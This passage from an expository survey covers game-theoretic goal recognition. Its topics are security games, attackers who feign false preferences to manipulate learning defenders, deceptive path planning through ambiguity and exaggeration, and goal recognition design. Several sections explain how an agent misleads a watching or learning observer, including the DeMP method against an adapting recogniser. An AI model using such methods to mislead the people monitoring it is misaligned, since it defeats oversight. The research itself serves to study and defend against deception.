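| 100% | 0% | 6.75 | 7 | Yes |
| 90% | 30% | 6.30 | 5.95 | No |
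| 100% | 30% | 6.08 | 5.95 | No |

When unwatched plans are safe and d is above 8/9, the agent in equilibrium chooses C with probability 0.39 and A and B with probability 0.30 each. The agent now chooses C most often because it is the least valuable plan, just as the agent with two targets had to attack the less valuable one more often. The observer will divide its attention among all three plans only if probability times value is the same for each. Evidence as strong as in the original example would then give C a posterior of 0.56.

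A slight improvement in the sensors, from just below 8/9 to just above it, can therefore turn C from an impossible plan into the most likely one. In the full game of Lisý and colleagues, the plans a rational agent might use depend partly on detection. But an observer who rules out a plan this way has to know both the values and the sensors accurately. If the agent actually values C at 10, the observer has given the agent's favourite plan a prior of 0, and no later evidence can raise it. Lisý and colleagues acknowledge that real agents are unlikely to be perfectly rational, and suggest a model of limited rationality as future work.

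### A guarantee against any opponent

The observer's conclusions about the plan depend on the agent's rationality, but a zero-sum solution limits the observer's expected loss even if the agent is irrational, because the observer's equilibrium strategy is also its minimax response. An observer who guards A with probability 10/19 has an expected loss of 47.4 whether the agent always attacks A, always attacks B or chooses by tossing a coin.

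The limit also holds if the agent's interests are not strictly opposed to the observer's, as Lisý and colleagues point out, though the strategy may then be far from the best one. Suppose a thief wants only something at B. An observer who knew this would always guard B and lose nothing, but one who kept to the 10/19 mix would still lose 47.4 on average.

The guarantee covers only the quantity in the payoff formula, which in the network game is the plan's value to the attacker. A plan worth 20 to the attacker might do 100 worth of damage to the network, so limiting the attacker's gain does not limit the owner's loss. To limit that loss, the owner would have to put the damage into the formula instead. The guarantee also requires accurate confusion matrices, a complete list of the agent's possible actions and an exact solution. Lisý and colleagues expect their search to approach an equilibrium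 but have not fully proved that it does.

### Protecting a target while the agent approaches

*Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) also uses a zero-sum game, but its observer can see every move the agent makes. The agent walks across a map towards one of several targets. At each step, the observer chooses one target to protect, without knowing which one the agent wants, and the agent cannot see the choice. Whenever the observer protects the true target, it gains q and the agent loses q. The agent also loses d with each step.

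Let f(s) be the probability that the observer protects the agent's true target when the agent is at place s. A step from s then has an expected cost to the agent of

d + q × f(s)

The agent takes the route with the lowest total cost. It may take a longer route through places where the observer is likely to protect the wrong target, but a very long detour gives the observer more chances to protect the right one. Ang and colleagues use linear programming to find the observer's best probabilities at every place on the map. On one small grid with two equally likely targets, q = 10 and d = 0, the observer's expected gain was 30, so it protected the true target for an average of three steps.

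Ang and colleagues consider only observers whose choice depends on where the agent is now. Like the cost-based formula for the posterior, this choice doesn't depend on how the agent got there. The restriction makes the problem much smaller, and they show that an agent facing such an observer gains nothing by basing its own choices on its past route. They leave open whether an observer that remembered the route could do better.

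Ang and colleagues' game is less pessimistic about the agent's goal than the network game. The network attacker chooses its plan, so the observer must prepare for whichever plan would gain the attacker most. In Ang and colleagues' game, the agent chooses only its route, and its target is drawn from a known prior distribution. The observer prepares for the worst route to each target but weighs the targets by their probability.

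The harm from a successful attack does not affect this observer's decisions. The payoff includes a value for reaching the target, but the agent always reaches it eventually and protecting the target does not reduce that value, so the observer loses that value whatever it does. Since q is also the same for every target, the observer has no reason to give extra protection to a target where an attack would be catastrophic. A designer could fix this by setting a larger q for targets where an attack would do more harm.

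### An agent that pretends to be the worst opponent

Both games require the observer to know what the agent wants and how much. An observer who lacks this information could try to learn it from earlier attacks, but the agent can then choose its attacks to mislead the observer. In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) worked out what an agent would choose to make the observer believe.

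They study Stackelberg security games, in which the observer first commits to a probability of guarding each target, and the agent learns these probabilities before attacking. Algorithms based on such games have helped schedule security at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard. In their example, the observer has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The agent gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B, and nothing if its attack fails.

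If the observer knows these values, it guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The agent's expected gain is then 0.75 whichever target it attacks. Researchers usually assume that the agent breaks such ties in the observer's favour, because the observer could make A the more attractive target by guarding it very slightly less. Under that assumption, the agent attacks A, and the observer's expected loss is 0.25.

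Now suppose the agent has always behaved as if A were also worth only 1. The observer learns to guard each target half the time. The agent still attacks A, but its expected gain rises to 1.5 and the observer's expected loss doubles to 0.5. The observer cannot detect the lie, because the agent keeps behaving exactly as an agent with the false values would.

The agent made the game look zero-sum by pretending that both targets were worth 1. The observer responded with its maximin strategy, which is the minimax response expressed in gains instead of losses. The observer could have worked out this strategy from its own losses without studying the agent. Gan and colleagues prove that leading the observer to a maximin strategy is always one of the agent's best lies in these games. When the maximin strategy leaves no target completely safe or completely unguarded, every optimal lie leads to it.

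Their proof assumes that the agent can imitate any set of values and never departs from the imitation. It also ignores both sides' gains and losses while the observer is learning, on the grounds that the observer will use the learned strategy for much longer.

The observer can reduce the damage by announcing in advance how it will use what it learns. In the example, it could announce that whenever the evidence pointed to guarding each target half the time, it would guard B with probability 0.49 instead. An agent imitating the false values would then have to attack B, since B would be slightly less protected. Its true expected gain would be 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would get by behaving honestly.

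Gan and colleagues score an announcement by dividing the observer's gain by what it would have gained if the same agent had been honest. The best announcement is the one whose lowest ratio is highest. As with the regret rule, losses the observer could not have avoided do not count against it. Comparing announcements by the observer's worst-case gain would not work, because no announcement can secure more than the maximin gain against an agent whose interests really are opposed. By that measure, ignoring manipulation altogether is already optimal.

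*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed that good announcements are hard to compute in general. Security games have a simpler structure, and the later work gives an efficient algorithm for a finite list of possible agents. The resulting announcement makes honesty the best choice for every agent on the list.

When the observer has no such list, Gan and colleagues suggest breaking ties at random. An honest agent loses nothing, since the tied targets are worth the same to it, but a lying agent may have to attack a target it doesn't want. In the two-target example, the lying agent's expected gain would fall from 1.5 to 1, which is still more than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

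In tests on randomly generated games, the observer lost very little by ignoring manipulation. The loss became large when Gan and colleagues added an agent with exactly opposed interests to the list of possible agents, because the others could then imitate it. The best announcement sometimes recovered almost all of what the observer would have gained from an honest agent. Manipulation is therefore most dangerous when the observer finds it plausible that the agent's interests are exactly opposed to its own.

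### Learning from an agent that plans ahead

*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that the result about zero-sum imitation does not hold in all Stackelberg games, but the maximin gain remains important. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that an agent who fakes its responses can lead the observer to accept any outcome that gives the observer at least its maximin gain. The agent does this by responding to each of the observer's other strategies in the way that hurts the observer most. It cannot push the observer below the maximin gain, because the observer can always secure that much by itself.

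This limit protects an observer only if the agent keeps up its pretence or the observer plays the maximin strategy. Suppose the observer in the opening example always guards the target where a permanent guard would have prevented the greater total loss from past attacks. An agent that keeps the same record always knows where the guard will be. It attacks the other target and succeeds every time, so the observer loses at least 90 per attack instead of an average of 47.4.

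Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues study opponents who learn in this way in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (2026). In one of their games, a player who announces any fixed strategy can expect to gain nothing, but a player who alternates between two actions gains 1 in about every other round for as long as the game lasts. Deception brings no benefit in other games, such as those where the learner has one action that is best whatever the other player does. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a similar sequence of attacks against a security planner that relies on past frequencies.

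More sophisticated learning does not necessarily solve the problem. Nguyen and Sinha (2022), in *The Art of Manipulation*, simulated an observer who fits a statistical model to all previous attacks before planning each new patrol, as one wildlife-protection system did to predict where poachers would strike. An attacker who planned a series of misleading attacks gained substantially, and the observer lost as a result. The attacker had to accept worse results at first to distort the model.

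An observer can exploit that early sacrifice by learning slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an agent that cares less about later rounds, valuing each one at a fraction γ of the round before. If the observer waits D rounds before using what it sees, the most that the agent will sacrifice in any round to mislead it is

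γ^D / (1 − γ)

on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, this is about 0.05, so the agent's behaviour is close to honest. The observer can then learn from it with a method that tolerates small errors. The delay does not work against an agent that cares as much about the distant future as about the present, and the observer has to use an uninformed strategy while it waits.

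The observer's loss also depends on how far the agent can depart from its natural behaviour. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) analyses this in a game about setting incentives, where the agent has a budget for manipulation over the whole game. With a budget of zero, the observer's total avoidable loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does the loss. In one case, a larger budget helped the observer because the agent's manipulation partly cancelled a bias in the observer's estimates.

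In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reach a more encouraging conclusion for observers willing to use probabilities. Their agent is fully strategic and as patient as the observer, who has a prior over the agent's possible preferences and wants the highest average gain. In randomly generated games, the probability that the observer can benefit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible preferences grows.

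They contrast this with earlier work on observers who maximise their worst-case gain and conclude that learning generally does not help those observers. In Gan and colleagues' example, an observer who assumed the worst would guard each target half the time, and no false evidence could make its expected loss exceed 0.5. But it would also lose 0.5 to an honest agent, even though learning that the agent preferred A would have cut the loss to 0.25.

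## Defending two possible targets against a moving agent

In the game that Ang and colleagues studied, the observer knows each target's probability before the agent sets out. *The Eater and the Mover Game* (Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a similar game on an open grid, but its observer does not have these probabilities.

The agent is the Mover, who is travelling to one of two goals to collect bananas. The observer is the Eater, who knows where both goals are but not which one the Mover wants. Each turn, the Mover moves one square up, down, left or right. The Eater sees the move and then eats one banana at either goal, or half a banana at each. The game ends when the Mover reaches its true goal. The Mover wants to find as many bananas as possible there, and the Eater wants to leave as few as possible. Bananas eaten at the other goal don't affect the result, and neither goal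 runs out.

The state of the game consists of the Mover's position and the number of bananas the Eater has eaten at each goal. Let b be the number eaten so far at a goal, and d the Mover's distance from it. The sum

c = b + d

is the total that the Eater would reach at that goal by eating there in every remaining turn, if the Mover took a shortest route. An Eater who knew the true goal could always achieve this total.

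### An equilibrium without probabilities

Rostobaya and colleagues treat the two possible goals as two separate games, in which the Eater has to use the same strategy because it cannot tell which game it is playing. If J₁ is the number of bananas it eats at goal 1 when that goal is real, and J₂ is the number it eats at goal 2 when that one is real, the Eater's score is

min(J₁, J₂)

Two strategies form an equilibrium if a Mover bound for goal 1 cannot lower J₁, a Mover bound for goal 2 cannot lower J₂, and the Eater cannot raise the smaller of the two. The Eater's equilibrium strategy is also its minimax response, stated in gains rather than losses. It guarantees a minimum score against any Mover, and no other strategy would score higher against the equilibrium Mover. An Eater that always ate at one goal would score 0, because it would eat nothing at the other.

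The strategies depend on two kinds of move, and every move on an open grid is one or the other. An ambiguous move takes the Mover closer to both goals or further from both. An explicit move takes it closer to one goal and further from the other.

The Mover takes a shortest route to its true goal and makes all the ambiguous moves first. After an explicit move, the Eater eats at the goal the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous move, it eats at the goal with the smaller c. If the two values are equal, it eats half a banana at each goal. The Eater's best possible total is lower at the goal with the smaller c, so missing a turn there matters more.

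### The game on the street grid

Goals A and B on the street grid suit this game well. Both are eight blocks north of the start, with A four blocks west and B four blocks east. Moving north is ambiguous, and moving west or east is explicit. Suppose A is real and the Eater has not eaten anything yet, so c is 12 for both goals.

The Mover goes north for eight blocks, and the Eater takes half a banana from each goal per turn, removing 4 from A. The Mover then goes west for four blocks, and the Eater takes 4 more from A. The Eater takes 8 bananas from A in total, but would have taken 12 if it had known the goal from the start.

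The table compares this route with alternatives. The last column is for an Eater who uses the cost-based formula with equal priors, eats at the more probable goal, and splits the banana if the two are equally probable.

| Route to A | Blocks walked | Eaten at A by the worst-case Eater | Eaten at A by an Eater who follows the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 north, 4 west | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 west, 8 north | 12 | 10 | 12 |
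| 1 east, 8 north, 5 west | 14 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 east, 8 north, 8 west (through B) | 20 | 10 | 4.5 |

The Mover can fool the Eater that follows the posterior by going just one block east. That block makes B the more probable goal, and B remains more probable while the Mover walks north, so the Eater spends nine turns in a row at the wrong goal. The worst-case Eater responds to the same block by eating one banana at B. It eats another at B after the first block north, which makes c equal for both goals, and then splits its bananas evenly between them until the Mover turns west.

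### Why faking fails and ambiguity works

Rostobaya and colleagues prove that the Mover never gains by approaching the false goal if the Eater uses its equilibrium strategy. If the Mover takes one step towards the false goal, the Eater eats a banana there, which cancels the reduction in distance, so c does not change at that goal. At the true goal, c rises by 1 because the Mover is further away. The Eater will therefore spend more of the later ambiguous turns at the false goal, which saves the Mover at most one banana at the true goal. But the Mover has to take an extra step to get back, during which the Eater eats a banana at the true goal, so the saving can at best cancel this loss.

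Their formula for the final total leads to a stronger conclusion. Let n be the number of ambiguous moves on a shortest route, and Δ the value of c at the true goal minus its value at the false one. When n is larger than the size of Δ, the Eater's total at the true goal is

c − (n + Δ)/2

A step towards the false goal raises both c and Δ by 1, so the total rises by half a banana. On the street grid, moving one block east raises the total from 12 − 8/2 = 8 to 13 − 9/2 = 8.5. When n is no larger than the size of Δ, the Mover loses a whole banana by taking a step towards the false goal.

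Ambiguity still works because the Eater cannot tell which goal an ambiguous move is meant for. When the two values of c are equal, each ambiguous move means the Eater eats half a banana less at the true goal. The order of the moves matters because an explicit move towards the true goal lowers Δ, which makes the Eater concentrate on that goal during later ambiguous moves. In an example by Rostobaya and colleagues, the Eater eats 4 bananas at the true goal if the Mover makes its ambiguous moves first, 5 if the Mover takes an equally short route with the explicit moves first, and 6 if the Mover starts by approaching the false goal.

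The worst-case Eater is therefore fully protected against exaggeration but only partly against ambiguity. It gives up some bananas when the Mover is careless or honest. If the Mover goes west first, the Eater who follows the posterior takes all 12 bananas and the worst-case Eater takes 10.

Rostobaya and colleagues give another example of this drawback, in which the Mover starts much closer to one goal. The worst-case Eater takes 3 bananas if goal 1 is real and 6 if goal 2 is real. An Eater who always split its banana after an ambiguous move would take 1.5 and 7, respectively. Splitting gives a higher average whenever the probability that goal 2 is real is above 0.6.

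The result depends on the rules. The Eater sees every move, knows both possible goals, and can divide its effort between them. It also acts after every step, so a detour by the Mover gives it extra turns. An observer who had to send its whole defence to one place early might still be deceived by a feint. Like the network-security game, this one has no harmless agents, so it cannot measure false alarms.

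### When the observer has prior probabilities

Several of the same researchers later gave the observer a prior and had it maximise its expected gain. Their paper, *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025), replaces the open grid with any network of routes between a start and two goals. The observer is now a defender who adds resources to one goal at each step and cannot move them later. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker wants to face as few resources as possible at its true goal.

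The defender's equilibrium strategy tracks how close the attacker has come to the more probable goal. New progress is the amount by which the latest step beats the attacker's previous closest distance. The defender chooses the more probable goal with probability

new progress / length of the step

and otherwise chooses the other one. An attacker who steps back and forth gets no credit for covering the same ground twice. Whatever route it takes to the more probable goal, it will on average face at least as many resources there as if the defender had known its goal.

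Suppose A is the more probable target on the street grid. Every block north is new progress towards A, so the defender puts all eight units there. A then ends up with 12 units if the attacker turns west, but B ends up with only 4 if it turns east. If p is the probability of A, the defender's expected total at the true goal is 4 + 8p. This is 8 when p is 0.5, the same as the worst-case Eater gets, and 11.2 when p is 0.9. In return for the higher average, the defender's guarantee at B falls from 8 units to 4.

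This strategy uses the prior only to decide which goal is more probable. A defender who gives A a probability of 0.51 acts the same as one who gives it 0.99. A small error in the prior can therefore leave the wrong goal almost undefended. The worst-case Eater cannot make this mistake because it has no prior.

The attacker's strategy is also less straightforward than the Mover's. An attacker bound for the more probable goal sometimes follows the route of one bound for the less probable goal for part of the way, even if this takes longer. It faces the same expected resources either way, but if it never did this, the defender could recognise an attacker bound for the less probable goal by its route and respond earlier.

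In one test on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, the goals had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal. A defender who followed a cost-based posterior averaged 11 against the same attacker. The defenders differed more at the individual goals. The equilibrium defender always expected to place 15 units at the more probable goal, which implies only 6 at the other. The defender who followed the posterior placed 15 at the less probable goal and an average of 8.3 at the more probable one.

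Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues also generated 200 larger maps at each of several obstacle densities. Against the equilibrium defender, ambiguous routes did better than exaggerated ones, though neither did as well as the attacker's equilibrium strategy. On a map without obstacles, the defender who followed the posterior did as well as the equilibrium defender, but the attacker had chosen its route to beat the equilibrium defender. The results on the street grid show how much worse the posterior-following defender could do against an attacker that knew its formula.

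### Hiding speed instead of a destination

An agent can also hide its abilities. *Deception in Differential Games* (Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues, 2024) considers two attackers approaching a circular target from different directions. A turret at the centre stops an attacker by turning to point at it before it reaches the target. The turret knows that both attackers have the same top speed, but not whether that speed is high or low.

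From some starting positions, the turret can stop both attackers if they are slow, by turning clockwise first. If they are fast, it can stop only one, and it has to turn anticlockwise to do so.

| First turn | Attackers who get through if slow | Attackers who get through if fast | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Anticlockwise | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A minimax turret turns anticlockwise. A turret that minimises the expected number of successful attackers turns anticlockwise only if the probability that the attackers are fast is above 0.5. The regret rule does not favour either turn, since the largest regret is 1 for both.

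The attackers can prolong the uncertainty by moving at the slow speed and choosing headings that do not reveal their top speed. Sometimes the turret can avoid having to guess by reaching a range of angles from which the same turn is right for either top speed. While the attackers keep their speed hidden, this range shrinks. If half its width is w, it disappears after w/α units of time, where α is the slow speed divided by the fast one. With speeds of 0.3 and 0.7 and a half-width of 0.2 radians, the turret has about 0.47 units of time to reach the range. It turns at 1 radian per unit of time, so it must start within about 0.47 radians of the centre of the range.

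When the turret cannot get there in time, Shishika and colleagues show that the attackers risk nothing by hiding their speed. The minimax turret avoids letting two fast attackers through, but it may let one slow attacker through when it could have stopped both. Assuming the worst about an agent's abilities can therefore help a weak agent, because the observer prepares for a strong one.

### More than two goals

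*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) extends the Bayesian approach to any number of goals. It also reverses the roles, so that the defender knows which asset is real and spreads its resources to mislead the attacker. Linear programming gives the equilibrium strategies for both sides. The players still use probabilities, so the results do not show how a worst-case Eater should act with more than two goals.

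Dividing the defence would probably protect less as the number of goals grew. If eight moves brought the Mover equally close to five goals, an Eater who split each banana equally among those goals would have eaten only 1.6 bananas at each, compared with 4 if there were two goals.

### Steering the observer's response

An agent can also assume the worst about the observer. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that crosses a grid while an observer waits to place an obstacle at one of several points. A conservative agent would plan for the most damaging obstacle at every step, which limits how badly it can do. Suttle and colleagues try to improve on this worst case by having the agent lead the observer to choose a less damaging obstacle.

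Their observer forms beliefs in the same way as the one studied by Savas and colleagues. Let b(G) be the probability it gives to goal G, and J(i, G) the agent's cost of reaching G after intervention i. The observer chooses the intervention with the highest expected cost to the agent. Suttle and colleagues define two measures of what the agent's path gives away:

value to the observer = max over i of Σ b(G) × J(i, G)

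cost to the agent = J(i\*, G\*)

Here i\* is the intervention the observer would choose with its current beliefs, and G\* is the agent's true goal. An agent that keeps the first measure low tends to behave ambiguously, because the observer cannot expect much from any intervention. An agent that keeps the second low tends to exaggerate, because it wants the observer to choose the wrong intervention. A path that changes the observer's beliefs but not its choice does not affect the second measure.

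Suppose the agent is heading for A, and the observer can block the bridge to A, block the bridge to B or obstruct a road that leads to both.

| Intervention | Agent's cost if heading for A | Agent's cost if heading for B | Smallest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the bridge to A | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the bridge to B | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Obstruct the shared road | 14 | 14 | 14 |

An observer who follows its beliefs always blocks the bridge to the more probable goal, because this imposes an expected cost of at least 15 on the agent, while obstructing the shared road imposes only 14. An agent heading for A can therefore reduce its cost from 20 to 10 by making B seem slightly more probable. A worst-case observer obstructs the shared road whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing from a detour meant to mislead it. But this observer also imposes a cost of only 14 on an honest agent,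 compared with 20 for an observer who follows its beliefs. The worst-case observer does better on average only if more than 60 per cent of agents would succeed in misleading an observer who follows its beliefs.

On two grids, Suttle and colleagues compared their methods with a conservative agent and with the ambiguity and exaggeration methods of Savas and colleagues, which assume that the observer only watches. Each agent followed its planned path until the observer intervened, then took the shortest remaining route. The researchers varied the intervention time and measured the length of the total path as a multiple of the shortest path.

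The results depended on when the observer intervened. Suttle and colleagues identify a critical window on each grid, during which the observer's beliefs are sensitive to the agent's position and the intervention greatly affects the agent's cost. The window ran from steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and from steps 19 to 30 on the second. In the first window, the new methods beat the older ones and matched or beat the conservative agent. In the second, they again matched or beat the conservative agent and beat the older exaggeration method, but the older ambiguity method overtook them after step 26. Outside the windows the results were mixed, and on the first grid the older methods did better.

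The second grid also shows why it helps to consider the observer's options. The observer could affect the cost of reaching only two of the goals. An agent using the older exaggeration method took detours towards other goals, and these detours could not change the observer's choice.

The new methods are also faster to compute than conservative planning. The conservative agent has to plan for every combination of what it might know about the possible obstacles, and each additional obstacle can double the number of combinations. The computation for the new methods grows only in proportion to the number of obstacles.

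The agent gives up the conservative guarantee in return for these advantages. Suttle and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a naive observer, which does not allow for deception. In both grids, the observer chose its intervention using the beliefs that the agent was trying to influence. The tests do not include a worst-case observer, which would ignore those beliefs. Such an observer might still choose a poor intervention, but not because of the agent's path.

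### Deceiving an observer who learns from past journeys

A naive observer can become harder to deceive if it learns where earlier journeys ended. Cao and colleagues trained an observer to recognise goals from honest journeys, then set it against a deceptive agent for 400 episodes. In each episode, the observer saw between 40 and 60 per cent of the agent's path and assigned probabilities to five goals. It then saw the true goal and the whole path, and updated its model, a neural network for processing sequences. The agent received the observer's probabilities and could change its strategy.

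Because the observer keeps improving, an agent that only reacts to each prediction is always adapting to an outdated version of it. Cao and colleagues designed Deceptive Meta Planning (DeMP) to reduce this delay. After each episode, the agent adjusts its strategy to lower the probability the observer assigns to the true goal and to make the observer's probabilities across goals more equal. After every two episodes, it also adjusts the starting point for its next round of learning so it can adapt faster.

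Cao and colleagues compared DeMP with an honest agent, two existing methods for ambiguous paths and a naive learner that made only the adjustment after each episode. They used 49 × 49 and 100 × 100 grids and repeated each experiment 100 times. The observer gradually learned to recognise the paths of every agent except DeMP. DeMP kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, though its paths were slightly longer. When DeMP made its second adjustment after every episode instead of every two, it did about as well as the naive learner.

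Cao and colleagues attribute DeMP's success to anticipating how the observer will learn. Their mathematical argument relies on second-order terms, which describe how the agent's path changes the observer's next update. But their program uses a first-order approximation to save computation, so the experiments don't show that anticipation caused the improvement. DeMP's paths also varied much more than the naive learner's, which may have been enough to confuse an observer that made only one small update per episode.

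How often the true goal changed also matters. Cao and colleagues describe it in one place as chosen again for each episode and in another as part of a setting chosen at the start of an experiment. If it stayed the same for all 400 episodes, an observer could have identified it by counting past destinations, without watching the agent move.

In the main experiment, the observer only made predictions, and all five goals were equally important, so a worst-case assumption would have given it no reason to prefer one over another. A second experiment added a pirate that headed for the goal the observer rated most probable and tried to intercept the agent on the way. Cao and colleagues ran 100 trials with the agents and observers as they were after 50, 200 and 400 episodes. The pirate caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but it caught DeMP least often at each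 stage.

A worst-case pirate would ignore these predictions and choose the position that maximised its chance of interception at the goal hardest to cover, so DeMP could not have lured it towards a false goal. But with five goals on a 49 × 49 grid, the pirate might have been too far from all of them to catch anyone, including the honest agent.

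## Redesigning the environment so that goals show sooner

Most of the observers described so far could not change the map. An observer who controls the map can change it before anyone arrives, so that agents with different goals have to take different routes early. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) named this task and introduced a way to measure success. A redesign affects everyone who enters, whereas RESC's test turn provokes a reaction from one opponent during a battle.

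### An airport with one barrier

One example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international flights. Each gate is six steps away, four forward and two to the side. Passengers move forward or sideways and always take a shortest route. A passenger bound for either gate can walk four steps forward before turning, and until then the observer cannot tell which gate the passenger is heading for.

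Keren and colleagues call a path non-distinctive if it could be the beginning of a cheapest route to two or more goals. Worst case distinctiveness, or wcd, is the length of the longest such path:

wcd = max |π| over all non-distinctive paths π

In the hall the wcd is 4. If the airport puts a barrier across the first step forward, every passenger has to turn left or right on entering, and the wcd falls to 0. Both gates are still six steps away, but passengers lose some freedom because the number of shortest routes to each gate falls from 15 to 5. Keren and colleagues don't allow a redesign to lengthen the shortest route to any goal, and among designs with the same wcd, they prefer the one with the fewest changes.

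The "worst case" here is the longest ambiguous path, not the most harmful goal. The definition contains no harm values or probabilities. Two adjacent coffee shops at the end of a long hall could determine the wcd of a whole airport, even though the observer doesn't care which one a passenger visits. Choosing the design with the lowest wcd resembles choosing a minimax response, but it limits how long the agent's goal can stay ambiguous rather than the observer's loss.

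The two kinds of worst case are still connected. Suppose the observer treats every passenger as bound for the domestic gate until the passenger's route rules it out. Without the barrier, the observer can wrongly suspect international passengers for four steps. The barrier ends that suspicion at the first step, provided that everyone takes a shortest route.

Listing every shortest route would be slow on a large map, so Keren and colleagues give a planner an artificial problem. Two imaginary travellers set out together, one heading for each goal, and the planner minimises their total number of steps, minus a small amount ε for each step they take together. The plan with the lowest total keeps them together for as long as possible. In the airport that total is 12 − 4ε, and the four shared steps are the wcd. ε has to be small enough that a detour never lowers the total, which here means less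 than 1/6. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the longest result.

A second program looks for the best redesign by removing one action, then two, and so on. It saves time by considering only actions on the routes that produced the current wcd. Removing any other action would leave those routes open and the wcd unchanged.

### Agents that can afford a detour

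A deceptive agent may not take a shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, therefore give each agent a detour budget b, which lets it take any route to its goal that is at most b longer than the shortest. This suits newcomers who do not know the building and deceivers who have a deadline but some time to spare.

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) revisit the airport example in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, this time with a budget of two steps. The wcd rises from 4 to 6, and the single barrier no longer reduces it. Reducing it to 0 takes three barriers.

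The 2015 paper also analyses a special case called bounded deception, in which one goal is a sensitive point and only agents heading there have a detour budget. All other agents take a shortest route. The analysis measures how far an agent bound for the sensitive point can follow a shortest route to another goal and still reach the sensitive point within budget.

On the street grid, let A be the sensitive target and B a harmless one. An agent bound for A can start along a shortest route to B, walking eight blocks north and b/2 blocks east, and still reach A in 12 + b blocks. The ambiguous stretch is 8 + b/2 blocks. If agents bound for B may also make detours, it is 8 + b blocks, because an agent can walk back and forth at the midpoint without favouring either target. The table shows what happens when the observer blocks the first street north of the start.

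| Spare blocks (b) | wcd if only agents bound for A may detour: no barrier | One barrier | wcd if everyone may detour: no barrier | One barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

With two spare blocks, the agent can cancel the whole benefit of the barrier by going one block east, eight north and five west, the same route that misled the Eater who followed the posterior. An observer that relies on the wcd of 0 wrongly rules out A, the agent's true target, as soon as the agent turns east.

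Eight barriers along the east side of the street running north from the start would work better. Both targets would still be 12 blocks away, but an agent with two spare blocks could go only one block east before having to turn back. With four spare blocks, it could walk around the far end of the barriers if the streets continued beyond the targets.

Keren and colleagues prove that a larger budget can never lower the wcd. The size of any increase depends on the environment. In the 2019 experiments, a budget of three steps raised the average wcd from 10.1 to 12.1 in grid navigation, but from 1.2 to 8.5 in a set of problems called Depots. An observer who slightly underestimates the budget may therefore greatly underestimate how long a deceiver can hide its goal.

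### Missing and noisy sensors

The observer may also miss some of the agent's actions. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) adds a sensor model that lists the readings each action might produce, including no reading. A path is now non-distinctive if any sequence of readings it could produce would also fit another goal. At the airport, missing sensors near the entrance let a passenger take one step without revealing their goal, even with the barrier in place. Adding one sensor brings the wcd back to 0.

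This version is cautious in a second way because it doesn't account for how likely each reading is. A left turn counts as ambiguous even if a camera misreads it only once in a million times.

Keren and colleagues present the method as a tool for the person being watched. Anyone who knows the layout and the sensors can use the designer's calculation of the wcd to plan a deception, because it also produces a path that may hide the agent's goal for that long. If the agent considers only optimal routes, this path is as efficient as any other route to its goal. A phone user could compare the wcd with location tracking on and off before deciding whether to allow it.

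Actions can also have uncertain results. In *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design*, Wayllace, Keren and colleagues consider an agent that sometimes ends up somewhere it did not intend, and an observer who sees only when the agent passes from one zone to another. In a small worked example, dividing one zone into two lowers the expected wcd from 2.2 to 2.0.

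### How much redesign shortened the ambiguity

In 2014, Keren and colleagues tested their method on 710 problems from four standard planning domains, allowing 30 minutes for each. They lowered the wcd in 47 per cent of problems in one grid domain and 21 per cent in another, but in only 14 per cent of delivery problems and 9 per cent of block-stacking problems. The average reduction, which seems to cover only the problems where they found one, was about 3.4 steps in the first three domains and 1 step in block stacking.

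The 2015 experiments allowed agents up to four spare steps and the search up to an hour. Removing at most four actions lowered the wcd in 35 to 87 per cent of problems, depending on the domain. The search often ran out of time, so better designs may exist. These problems differed from the earlier ones, so the higher percentages do not show that redesign works better against agents who make detours.

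In the 2019 experiments on grid navigation with full observation and no detours, the average wcd was 10.1, and up to four changes to the environment lowered it by an average of 1.29. An observer would still have to decide what to assume during long stretches of ambiguous behaviour.

Redesign often fails because every goal must keep a route as short as before. If a goal has only one shortest route, the designer cannot close any part of it. In a set of intrusion-detection problems, restricting the agent's actions never lowered the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd), the maximum number of steps an agent can take before its goal becomes clear. When some actions were hidden, adding sensors lowered the wcd in 71 per cent of those problems. If an observer cannot inconvenience legitimate users, better sensors may be the only option.

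### When one rare path decides the design

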